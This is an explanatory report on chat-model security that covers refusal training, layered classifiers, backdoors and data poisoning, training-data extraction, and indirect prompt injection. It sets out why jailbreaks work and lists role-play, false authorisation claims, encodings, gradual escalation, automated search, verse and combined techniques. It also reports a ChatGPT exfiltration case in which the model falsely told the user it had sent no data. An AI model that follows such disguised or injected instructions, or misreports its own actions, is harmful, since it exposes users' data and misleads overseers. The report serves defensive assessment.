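# Security risks of ChatGPT and similar chat models: jailbreaks, backdoors and how well safeguards hold

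## How chat models are trained and guarded

A chat model is a program that produces text in answer to what a person types. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimated 100 million monthly users less than three months later. Anthropic's Claude is one of its main rivals. People use these models to draft letters, understand a diagnosis or repair code, but the same abilities can help someone write malware or handle a pathogen. Developers therefore train the models to refuse harmful requests, and they add filters, monitoring and limits on access. Together these measures are the model's safeguards. Since early 2023 researchers have published ways to word prompts that get past these safeguards (jailbreaks) and ways to plant hidden behaviour in a model during training (backdoors).

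Safeguards that work in demonstrations and ordinary use may fail against someone who keeps trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded safely to 94.3% of a set of severe biology prompts. When OpenAI's automated attackers wrote prompts to get past GPT models, Sol refused only 10.3% of those in the severe biology category. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 99.8% and 98.2% on the same two tests. Both tests ran on the model without the filters that surround it in the product, and OpenAI warns that such attack prompts are a poor guide to everyday traffic. Even a safeguard with a high refusal rate can fail against a persistent attacker. If it stops 99 attempts in 100 and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

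### From web text to a model that refuses

Training runs through several stages, and at each one somebody outside the developer's core team supplies part of the material.

Pretraining comes first and uses far more text than any later stage. Developers collect huge quantities of writing, often from the web (Abdali, Anarfi and colleagues, 2024, *Securing Large Language Models*), and have the model predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the millions to trillions of numbers that determine its output. A model that predicts well has learned grammar, facts and programming languages, along with whatever the text contained about poisons and break-ins.

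Much of a chat model's training text comes from strangers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which the company released on 1 September, lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Anthropic's web crawler follows site owners' instructions about what it may collect and stays out of pages that require a login. The company also removes duplicates and filters the data. Fable 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so a page a stranger posted that spring could have shaped a model on sale by September. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives assessors a starting point for another of its models, Claude Opus 5.

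A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, because many web pages look like that. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on example instructions paired with good answers, until it follows instructions that were not in the training examples. Hired writers compose some of the pairs, and other models generate some.

It is easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes advantage of that. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better. From many such choices developers train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score, r. In the standard version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

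P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores 2 points higher than the other has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until this formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the instruction-tuned version. The choices come largely from people the developer never meets. Anthropic, for example, finds crowd workers through outside data-work platforms to select preferred answers, evaluate safety and carry out adversarial testing. Since the reward model only approximates their judgement, training also pushes the chat model towards answers that the reward model scores too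 highly.

Training no longer relies on human choices alone. Anthropic trains its models towards the values in a document it calls a constitution. OpenAI trains its models to reason at length before they answer, which it says makes them better at following its written policies.

Developers also teach models to refuse harmful requests during this later training. For biology, OpenAI trained Astra on synthetic examples, real users' conversations and mixtures of the two, starting from scenarios of how someone might pursue a weapon. It then added disguised requests written by an automated attacker, to train the model on such tricks before the public tried them. Too much of this training makes a model refuse harmless questions. Astra avoided needless refusals on 97.8% of benign biology prompts, compared with 98.9% for Sol.

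Refusal training does not reliably erase what a model learned in pretraining. It makes the model tend to decline requests that resemble the training examples, so a harmful request in an unfamiliar form may not trigger a refusal. Both companies also produce "helpful-only" versions of their models, without the refusals, to measure what the model could do for an attacker who got past them.

### One harmful request, layer by layer

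A user might ask Claude Fable 5.1 for a working exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break into someone else's system.

A classifier checks each request before Fable 5.1 replies. A classifier is a separate, smaller model that reads inputs or outputs and flags or blocks harmful ones. To build its biology classifier, Anthropic writes rules for which content to allow, produces training examples from those rules and trains the smaller model on them (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, such checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier chats. A block can therefore come from text that the user never typed. Anthropic also sets a "safety margin" by having the classifiers deliberately block some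 requests that are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

If the classifier flags the exploit request, Fable 5.1 does not answer it. The chat apps instead pass the request to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user about the switch. Flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. A weaker model gives an attacker less help, while a nurse or programmer flagged by mistake still gets a reply. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, such switches happened in under 5% of sessions on average by Anthropic's count, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported. The weaker model also has safeguards and may block the request again. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the hidden reasoning of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 outright, without passing them to another model, according to its *Why Claude switched models in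 your conversation with Opus 5*.

A user may word a request innocently enough to get past the classifier, but the model can still refuse it. Customers who build software on the model can tell which layer acted, because Anthropic labels both a refusal but adds a category to classifier blocks that identifies the classifier responsible.

Output checks can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. According to OpenAI, classifiers monitor Astra's activations (the internal numbers it computes while generating text) in higher-risk settings. When a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system holds back the text while a separate check determines whether to block it. In every conversation, a fast classifier also sorts messages by topic. Anything that touches biological, chemical or cyber risk goes to a slower reasoning model, which compares the response with a list of threats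 and blocks it if it is high-risk. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from these classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together.

The last layer of safeguards monitors accounts, because a patient attacker can split a harmful project into steps that each look permissible and spread them over several sessions. When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI reviews it with software and sometimes by hand. It can then monitor the account more closely, switch the model to a stricter refusal setting, cut off certain capabilities or ban the user. Such reviews need records, and when Anthropic launched Fable 5 it required all traffic to be kept for 30 days, overriding customers' zero-retention contracts, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the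 consultancy Forrester, lists the stated purposes as catching new attacks and abuse spread over many requests, and reports Anthropic's assurance that it will not train new models on the data. Buyers with confidential material have to weigh that retention against the added protection.

### What each kind of access leaves in place

Most of these layers run on the developer's servers, outside the model. Anthropic offers the same weights to the public as Fable 5.1 and to vetted users as Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. The safeguards an attacker has to defeat therefore depend on how they access the model.

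| Access | What the outsider controls | Safeguards that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Messages and uploaded files | All of them |
| Programming interface (API) | Also the standing instructions and the software around the model | Refusals, classifiers and account monitoring; in Anthropic's case, fallback only if the customer sets it up |
| Fine-tuning service | Also the examples for further training | Classifiers and account monitoring, if the developer runs them on customised models; refusals may weaken |
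| Downloadable weights | The whole model | Refusals, until someone trains them away |
| Influence over training data | Part of what the model learns from | Data filtering before training; classifiers afterwards, for the subjects they cover |

Safeguards can differ between a company's chat site and its API, and between its APIs. Anthropic's chat site adds safety instructions to every conversation, and in testing for its Anthropic system card those instructions improved the handling of harmful requests. API customers write their own instructions instead. One API account may also serve thousands of people, which makes it harder to monitor individual users. OpenAI lets customers attach an identifier for each end user so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole application. OpenAI also runs an additional monitor on Astra to catch the model acting outside its user's instructions,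 but does not apply it in the Chat Completions API, the older of its two main text interfaces.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, often a customer's own. It changes the same weights that produce the model's refusals, so the customer can partly change a safeguard that a chat user can only try to get around.

A person who downloads a model's weights and runs it on their own computer decides whether any classifier runs beside it, and no developer can see the conversation or close the account. Someone who steals the weights has the same control. This is one reason OpenAI encrypts the stored copies of Astra and monitors for attempts to steal them.

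Someone can influence a chat model's training data without having an account or ever using the model, for example by publishing web pages that a crawler will collect, contributing to a public dataset or taking a job rating answers. The safeguards in the finished product mainly check for misuse by users.

### Jailbreaks and backdoors

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The user creates it while using the model and needs only a chat window. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone planted in the model beforehand and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, phrase or pattern. To plant a backdoor, an attacker must influence the model's training, usually through data poisoning, which means placing harmful examples in the data that developers will use to train the model.

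Poisoning and backdoors overlap, but each can occur without the other. Abdali and colleagues point out that poisoned data can also leave a model with biases or falsehoods that need no trigger, and they count contamination through a supplier's carelessness as poisoning too. Someone who controls the weights can train in a backdoor without changing the original data.

Jailbreaks and backdoors differ in who they harm and how easily they can be detected. Users carry out jailbreaks, and the likely victims are other people. With a backdoor, the victim may be the user, such as a company that bought the model in good faith and sees it behave normally until the trigger appears. Testers can look for jailbreaks by attempting them, but a test that lacks the trigger will usually miss a backdoor. A developer can often block a jailbreak by adding a classifier on its servers, but a backdoor is in the model's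 weights, so every copy contains it. An attack can also combine the two, since a backdoor trigger may turn off the model's refusals for anyone who knows it.

A narrow jailbreak works only for a particular request or a small class of requests, while a universal jailbreak uses one method to bypass the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which gets an answer that falls inside the safety margin and was probably harmless.

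The distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. OpenAI reasons that a person pursuing a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with problems along the way. With narrow jailbreaks, this person must find a new one for each problem, and every failed attempt is another chance to be caught by account monitoring. A universal jailbreak removes most of that work. However, OpenAI acknowledges in its planning for cyberattacks that a narrow jailbreak can still be serious if it unlocks the one step an attacker could not manage alone.

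Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have ruled out universal jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote on 30 June 2026 that nobody had yet discovered one for Fable 5, after Anthropic, government testers and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards before launch. It added that making any model fully robust is probably impossible. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built on deep learning, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find. In its own searches on Astra, testers who could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development. OpenAI says it has put mitigations in place and is still testing them against adapted attacks.

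## Listing the risks and the attackers

Before choosing tests, an assessor needs a list of what could go wrong with a chat model and who might cause it. In *Beyond the Safeguards*, Derner and Batistič (May 2023) published an early list for ChatGPT. They knew of no other publication devoted to its security at the time. They typed prompts into the web version of 13 February 2023, which ran on GPT-3.5, and grouped what they observed and read under six risks: information gathering, malicious text, malicious code, personal data, fraudulent services and unethical content. These categories are still useful, though the product has changed a great deal since and some important attacks fit none of them.

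### What the 2023 study tried

ChatGPT gathered information and wrote malicious text without a jailbreak. When Derner and Batistič asked which IT systems a certain bank used, it said it had no access to real-time or confidential information, then named products from five suppliers. An attacker could use such a list to look for known flaws or to write a believable e-mail to the bank's staff, although Derner and Batistič warn that someone has to check the output. They also asked for an e-mail telling employees about a pay rise and asking them to enable macros (small programs inside office documents) in an attached spreadsheet. ChatGPT wrote it without objection. The e-mail would be an ordinary personnel notice if the spreadsheet were harmless, but with a malicious one attached it is phishing, a message that tricks people into installing malware or giving up passwords.

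ChatGPT refused to write code that exploits a notorious flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java logging library. The researchers then claimed to be doing authorised testing. ChatGPT repeated that it could not write malicious code, but it supplied a short sample for checking whether a system had the flaw, with a warning to test only with permission. The researchers masked parts of the sample in print and present the exchange as a way to get around the filter. The case is mild, since a security team with a genuine contract would want the same answer, but ChatGPT changed its answer because of a claim it could not check.

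To get past other refusals, the researchers described to ChatGPT an invented "Developer mode" in which it was supposed to follow every instruction. The paper omits the exact wording. In this mode, ChatGPT passed on rumours about a well-known politician's affairs, with a caution that they were unconfirmed. It also wrote a racist generalisation in answer to a question it had refused in its normal mode. The effect seemed to fade as a conversation grew longer, unless the user reminded ChatGPT of its role. ChatGPT still disclosed no private data about ordinary people, only public information mixed with some apparent inventions.

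The authors ran no tests of fraudulent services but collected reports of fake ChatGPT apps and websites that stole card details and passwords or installed malware.

The evidence is thin, as the researchers acknowledge. They tested one version of one product with a few handmade examples and calculated no attack success rates. Their results show that a failure was possible in February 2023, but not how often it happened. Brief trials with GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, gave similar results. They mention backdoors only in passing, citing BadGPT, an early attack on RLHF that its inventors had tested only on the older model GPT-2.

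### How the six risks stand now

Information gathering has probably become easier. In 2023 ChatGPT answered the question about the bank from its training text. It can now browse the web, open links and connect to a user's Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive or GitHub account, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026). Current web pages should give an attacker better answers than old training text, though this is an inference from the new features, not a measurement.

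Phishing text remains hard to stop. Xiang, Li and Li (2025) still list it as a threat in *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* and say that evasive wording gets past OpenAI's restrictions on risky keywords. Their review is weak evidence, since it dates ChatGPT's first release to 2018 and calls GPT-4 the latest version in August 2025. The pay-rise e-mail is a better reason to expect the problem to last. The harm came from the attachment, which the model never received, and a model that refused every request for such an e-mail would also refuse personnel staff writing genuine ones.

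Developers have tightened their safeguards most visibly around malicious code. Anthropic, for example, reserves its looser cybersecurity safeguards for vetted users, so testers can prove their authorisation to the company beforehand instead of asserting it in the chat. However, ProcessOnline's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* covers findings by the security company Dragos that AI speeds up the use of known weaknesses, such as default passwords, in attacks on industrial control systems.

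A model can also write insecure code for an honest programmer. *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (Derner, Batistič and colleagues, 2023) mentions this risk only in its review of earlier work, citing an experiment in which programmers with AI assistance introduced just 10% more security issues than a control group. But a company may still end up with many more flaws if it accepts far more code because a model wrote it quickly.

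Fraud around chat models has spread from fake apps to stolen accounts. *Signing in without actually signing in*, by the login-security company Okta, describes a Windows computer in Israel whose user had downloaded a doctored copy of a game. Malware in the game collected ChatGPT session data, the stored proof that someone has already logged in. Criminals have tools that search large hauls of such data for accounts at AI services. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which thieves connected stolen credentials within minutes to "transfer stations", which send huge numbers of requests through AI accounts. The charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone contained the theft. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, so their examples may be more severe than average. Stolen accounts also weaken the developer's monitoring,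 because its records attribute the thief's requests to the victim.

The June 2025 version of the survey by Abdali and colleagues still lists toxic and discriminatory text among the misuses of language models. OpenAI's reasoning monitor for GPT-6 Astra covers biological, chemical and cyber risks. A business mainly worried about a chatbot insulting its customers should therefore ask the developer what catches abusive text, and test that safeguard separately.

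Of the six risks, the one to personal data has changed the most. The 2023 study tested what ChatGPT would say about people, but data can also leak from the servers around a model, from companies that handle prompts, from training text and through connected accounts.

### Leaks of what users type

Derner and Batistič asked ChatGPT to quote the latest question it had received. It answered, "What is the meaning of life?", which they thought was made up. Other people's chats did leak a few weeks later, but through ordinary server software.

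ChatGPT's servers kept user data in a cache and reused a pool of connections to it, according to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection and the next person's request could pick it up. This usually caused an error, but sometimes the leftover data had the expected format and one user saw another's details. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI made a server change that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests, and each connection then had a small chance of returning the wrong data.

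Some users saw the titles of other people's chats and possibly the first message of a new conversation. The bug may also have exposed payment information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. This included names, e-mail and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full numbers. OpenAI believes very few people's data reached someone else, because a subscriber had to open a particular e-mail or account page during the window. It has since added a check that data from the store belongs to the user who requested it. Jailbreak tests would not have found this bug, so a buyer should ask about a supplier's conventional security as well as its model.

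Prompts may also pass through more companies than the user realises. Between July and November 2026, researchers at Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing unique web addresses and login credentials planted as bait. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that outsiders visited the addresses and used the credentials. Dragos found evidence of break-ins at providers and of unauthorised access by companies that supply models through online marketplaces. The two million figure counts prompts sent, so it doesn't show how often secrets were stolen. The findings still give companies good reason to keep live passwords out of prompts and to ask which firms handle those prompts on the way to the model.

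### Training text that a model repeats

A model can also disclose information that its users never typed. Abdali and colleagues distinguish memorisation, in which a model reproduces specific training examples, from data leakage, in which its answer exposes private information. Memorisation does not always leak private information, since the memorised text may be something public, such as a news headline. A model may also leak a private fact that no single training text states, by inferring it from several texts.

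In ordinary use, ChatGPT seemed to repeat almost none of its training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) generated 50 million tokens with it and compared them with nine terabytes of public web text. They counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, to avoid treating common phrases as copies. Such matches made up 0.02% of ChatGPT's output, against about 0.85% for a related OpenAI model not tuned for conversation.

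Nasr and colleagues found a kind of prompt that made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and emit passages from its pretraining text. They collected more than 10,000 different passages for $200. Of the 15,000 outputs they checked for personal details, such as phone numbers and e-mail addresses, 16.9% contained real ones that the model had memorised. They told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August 2023 and allowed 90 days before publishing. Their method did not work on the other commercial models they tried.

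Chat training had hidden the memorised text without removing it, so a model that rarely copies text in normal conversation may still reveal its training data when attacked. The problem persisted after that version of ChatGPT. In 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered copyrighted text from four commercial models, including a few nearly complete books, although most attempts yielded a tenth of a book or less (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Copied novels are more a copyright problem than a privacy problem, but they show that safeguards still do not reliably stop models from revealing training text.

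A company that fine-tunes a model on customer records should plan for the model to leak some of them. Abdali and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuned models leaked data from both pretraining and fine-tuning. Removing the records known to leak and retraining could put previously safe ones at risk, so it is safer to leave sensitive records out from the start.

### Prompt injection

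Prompt injection means giving a model instructions that override or conflict with those of its user or operator. In its indirect form, an attacker places the instructions in a web page, e-mail or file, and the model reads them while doing a task for a user. Unlike someone who attempts a jailbreak, this user is usually the victim and may have asked only for a summary.

A model receives the user's request and the material it must work on as text, and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from someone else's. *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (The Hacker News, 2026) attributes an attack on Microsoft's assistant, and similar attacks on other language models, to this weakness. Refusal training offers limited help because an instruction to open a link or forward a summary is harmless when it comes from the user, so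 the model would have to detect that it came from someone else.

Radware, a security company, showed how this can work against a mailbox connected to ChatGPT. An attacker sends an e-mail containing instructions. When the user later asks ChatGPT to do something with the inbox, ChatGPT reads the message and sends private data to the attacker. After an earlier version of the attack, OpenAI restricted how ChatGPT could open web links. A Radware researcher got around the restriction and reported the flaw in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The first fix had blocked one way of sending data out, but the model still tended to follow instructions in what it read.

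Users can also unknowingly paste an attacker's instructions into the chat. Check Point, another security company, found that a single malicious prompt could make ChatGPT secretly send messages and uploaded files to an outside server. An attacker might publish such a prompt as a productivity tip. When the researchers tried the attack on a PDF of medical test results and asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the information to anyone, it replied that it had not. Investigators should therefore check network records rather than rely on the model's own account. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026 and that it is unknown whether criminals had used it.

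Limiting where data can go helps even when a model follows the wrong instructions. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), OpenAI introduced an optional Lockdown Mode for this purpose in June 2026, but Check Point found a way round it through another feature of the application, which OpenAI fixed on 18 September. Risk also varies by product edition, as the attack on Microsoft's assistant did not affect enterprise customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot. An assessor should test the exact edition and settings that staff will use.

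### Writing a threat model

A threat model is a short written statement of who might attack a system, how they could do it and what would follow. It turns a general list of risks into tests for a particular product. A useful worksheet has five questions.

Security specialists commonly separate confidentiality (only the intended people see information), integrity (nobody alters it unnoticed) and availability (the system works when people need it). Derner and colleagues apply these categories to chat models and also sort attacks by target: the user, the model or a third party. For example, an eavesdropper who reads a lawyer's prompts breaches confidentiality, while someone who secretly changes the lawyer's request so that the model returns fictional cases breaches integrity. Their scheme covers only attacks through prompts and responses, not the hosting infrastructure or backdoors from training,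 so a buyer who relied on it alone would miss the cause of the March 2023 leak.

Attackers such as a bored teenager, a thief and a dishonest employee want different things and will give up at different points. It also helps to list people who do harm by accident, such as a colleague who pastes a password into a chat.

An attacker's access can range from a chat window to the model's weights or training data. Prompt injection relies on another kind of access, the ability to put text where the model will read it.

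The worksheet should list the effort needed to discover an attack separately from the effort needed to repeat it. Nasr and colleagues needed expertise to find their method, but afterwards each extracted passage cost about two cents. Attackers who can retry without limit or copy a published method need far less skill than the method's inventor.

The description of each risk's harm should include the victim, the estimated size of the loss and whether anyone can undo it. For example, a company can delete an offensive reply but cannot recall a leaked medical record.

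The worksheet below covers a shop's public chatbot, a company assistant that reads mail and documents, and a model downloaded from an unknown publisher. The entries are examples, and a real assessor would add names, systems and sums of money.

| Question | Public chatbot | Company assistant | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs protecting? | The shop's reputation and budget, customers' chats, people whom misuse could harm | Mail, files and any passwords in them; accurate summaries | Correct output and the systems that use it |
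| From whom? | Pranksters, people seeking free use of the model, criminals | Outsiders who can send text to staff; employees seeking files they may not open | The publisher, or someone who altered the model or its training data |
| With what access? | A chat window, perhaps without an account | An e-mail address or shared folder that the assistant reads | The weights or training data before the download; possibly some inputs afterwards |
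| At what effort? | Minutes per attempt, with many retries | Skill to find a method, then one message per attempt | Tampering once, with little extra cost per victim |
| With what harm? | Abusive replies, large bills, occasional help with a crime | Confidential data leaves without the user noticing | Hidden behaviour in every copy, at a moment the attacker chooses |

The shop should first ask whether its chatbot needs to discuss anything beyond orders and deliveries. Narrowing the chatbot's task and limiting how many messages each visitor can send reduce both abuse and cost. The shop could also lose access to the model because of its visitors' misuse. All visitors share the shop's API account, so if the model's developer detects serious misuse, it may act against the whole shop unless the shop passes on an identifier for each visitor.

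Testing the company assistant only with harmful requests would miss much of the danger, because an instruction to send a file can look like normal office work. Testers should instead plant harmless instructions in e-mails and documents, then check whether the assistant follows them and whether any data leaves the company. The company can limit the damage by restricting which files the assistant may read and where it may send information. It should also update the worksheet whenever the assistant gains a new connection. An assistant that could only answer questions last year may now read the whole mailbox, so anyone who can e-mail that mailbox can reach the assistant.

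Running a downloaded model on one's own computers means that no outside provider receives the prompts and nobody can steal an API key to run up a bill. But the buyer has to trust weights whose history they may not know, and a successful trial is weak evidence that they are safe, because a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. The possible harm depends largely on what the model is connected to. If it drafts product descriptions that an editor reads, the editor can catch strange output before customers see it. If it writes code that goes straight into a payment system, or reads documents from outsiders who might include a trigger, an attacker could use a backdoor to get in and steal something valuable.

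## Choosing which jailbreaks to test for

After listing the likely attackers, an assessor can choose which jailbreaks to test by looking at why refusals fail. Each reason predicts a class of inputs that may work, including some that nobody has published. Copying prompts from a forum is a poor way to choose, because the developer can read the forum too. The Indian Express reports that people also keep some jailbreaks to themselves so that companies won't close them.

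### Why trained refusals fail

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons jailbreaks work. One, which they called competing objectives, is that chat models are trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these goals can conflict. An attacker can word a request so that refusing would break an instruction or be an unlikely continuation, and the model may then comply. The conflict persists during safety training because RLHF usually penalizes the model for moving too far from its earlier version. Wei and colleagues therefore doubted that larger models trained in the same way would avoid this conflict.

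The other cause is mismatched generalisation, in which a model learns to understand many kinds of input during pretraining but learns to refuse harmful requests in only some of them.

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the developers' own red teaming. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests and Claude with none. To test competing objectives, they added rules about wording that left little room for a normal refusal, and GPT-4 complied with 25% of the requests. When they reversed the rules, it complied with none, so the content of the rules mattered, not just the extra text.

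To test mismatched generalisation, Wei and colleagues wrote requests in a standard computer encoding and asked for answers in the same encoding. GPT-4 complied with 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely complied, but mostly because it couldn't read the encoding, and 91% of its answers were too confused to classify. GPT-4 was generally harder to jailbreak, but its ability to read the encoding gave it a weakness that GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked. A buyer who upgrades to a stronger model should therefore repeat the tests. The evidence for both causes is indirect, because the researchers showed that attacks designed around them worked but could not inspect the companies' training data.

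Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked at which part of an answer refusal training changes. They compared the chat versions of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the base versions that had no safety training. At each position in a harmful answer, they measured how much the two versions disagreed about the next token, using a quantity called KL divergence:

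D = Σ p(t) × ln(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the probability that the chat version gives token t, q(t) is the probability that the base version gives it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero when the versions agree completely. In an invented example, if the chat version gave the first word of a refusal a 96% chance and the base version gave it 5%, D would be at least 2.7. Qi and colleagues found that D was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat version continued it much as the base version would.

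Researchers also tested models by supplying the first words of their answers. The base versions of Llama and Gemma, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of 330 harmful instructions. When the researchers began each answer with the opening of a refusal, the rates fell to as little as 2.1% and 1.0%. Training can therefore make a model look safe just by making those opening words more likely. The researchers also began the chat versions' answers with harmful text. As they supplied more of it, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

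Qi and colleagues trace this weakness to how models are trained. People rarely write training examples in which an answer starts to help and then refuses. During RLHF, the reward model scores answers the chat model wrote, and once these reliably open with a refusal, there are almost no bad openings left to correct. When the researchers added training examples that began with a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal, the model often became harder to jailbreak.

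*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a more general explanation. Each new token has to fit the text before it, so an answer that starts badly tends to continue badly, which may cause weaknesses beyond the opening words. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the refusal training of current models as shallow, but cites Qi and colleagues' 2024 work for the claim. An assessor should check the claim on the model being tested by reading whole answers, because a reply can open with a refusal and then help anyway.

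### Four groups of jailbreaks

Role-play and false context mainly exploit competing objectives. The user invents a fiction, gives the model a character or claims a legitimate purpose, and the model's training to follow instructions then works against its training to refuse. Derner and Batistič did this in 2023 when they described a "Developer mode" to ChatGPT and claimed to be authorised testers. Such claims still worked in 2026. The Indian Express reports that researchers at the security company LayerX got Claude to attack a computer network by telling it they were testing the network's defences. The flaw was still unfixed weeks after LayerX reported it, and fixing it could also stop companies from testing their own networks. Researchers in Sydney got a commercial model to produce a disinformation campaign about an Australian political party by calling it a simulation.

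Some jailbreaks exploit mismatched generalisation by keeping a request's meaning but putting it in a form that safety training covered thinly, such as a less common language, altered spelling, a code or verse. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) develops this idea by examining which areas of language each stage of training covers. An assessor can similarly list the languages and formats that a model handles well, then ask the developer for safety results in each.

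In gradual escalation, the user starts with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful one over several messages. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in their review *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge") that most safety training data consists of short, single exchanges, so it only partly covers long conversations. The model's earlier answers also become part of the text it continues. The next section covers how success rates grow over many turns.

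In automated search, a program instead of a person tries many versions of a prompt and keeps the promising ones. Some programs use signals from inside a model, while others have a second language model rewrite the prompt after each refusal. According to Qi and colleagues, searches of the first kind commonly try to make the model more likely to start its answer by complying, because that is an easy target and the rest of the answer tends to follow. A search can also produce prompts that use role-play or an odd style, so this group overlaps with the others.

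Attackers can combine techniques. Wei and colleagues tried three simple methods on Claude v1.3 that succeeded on 0%, 16% and 38% of requests when used alone, and on 66% when combined. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also examines combinations of techniques that a model blocks individually. A set of tests should therefore include at least a few combinations, even of techniques that have each failed alone.

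### When an attack carries over to another model

In 2023 Zou and colleagues showed that text strings found by automated search to jailbreak open models also worked on commercial ones. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) still cite this work in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* as evidence that one attack can generalise across model designs. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore gave less protection than it seemed to, since an attacker could develop attacks on a different model without risking the loss of an account.

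DW reports that major companies now regularly test and train their models against machine-made strings of this kind. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The search attack that relied most on a model's internal signals succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and never on OpenAI's o1-mini or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. It also succeeded 95% of the time on Qwen3-235B, an open model that Alibaba released in 2025, so newer models are not always more resistant.

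Xu and colleagues also tested transfer directly. They built prompts against four models and sent them to three others, then calculated a transfer ratio:

γ = η / α

α is the attack success rate on the model used to build the prompts and η is the rate on the new model. An attack that works 80% of the time on one model and 40% on the next has a ratio of 0.5. The attack that transferred best succeeded on 43% of attempts on average, with an average ratio of 0.46, so it lost more than half its strength on the way. Three attacks had ratios above 1. Xu and colleagues suggest that prompts built against a well-guarded model may fail there and still get through a weaker one. A buyer choosing a developer's smaller, cheaper model should not rely on test results for its largest.

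All three models that received the attacks were open and fairly small, with 3 to 27 billion weights, so these figures don't show how easily attacks now transfer to the leading commercial models. Replaying known prompts from other models is still an easy first test. If a prompt works, it exposes a real weakness, but its failure is only weak evidence of safety, because a determined attacker would adapt it. Matt Fredrikson, one of Zou's co-authors, who runs a company that sells security for AI systems, told The Indian Express that determined people can still get past these protections, sometimes without much effort.

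### Harmful requests in verse

Disguises written by people can work on different models without adaptation. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from nine providers. They wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, each containing a harmful request about cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation or loss of control over AI. Every model received every poem once, under the provider's default settings and with no follow-up. Three of the 25 models also judged all the answers by majority vote, and people checked a sample of the judgements.

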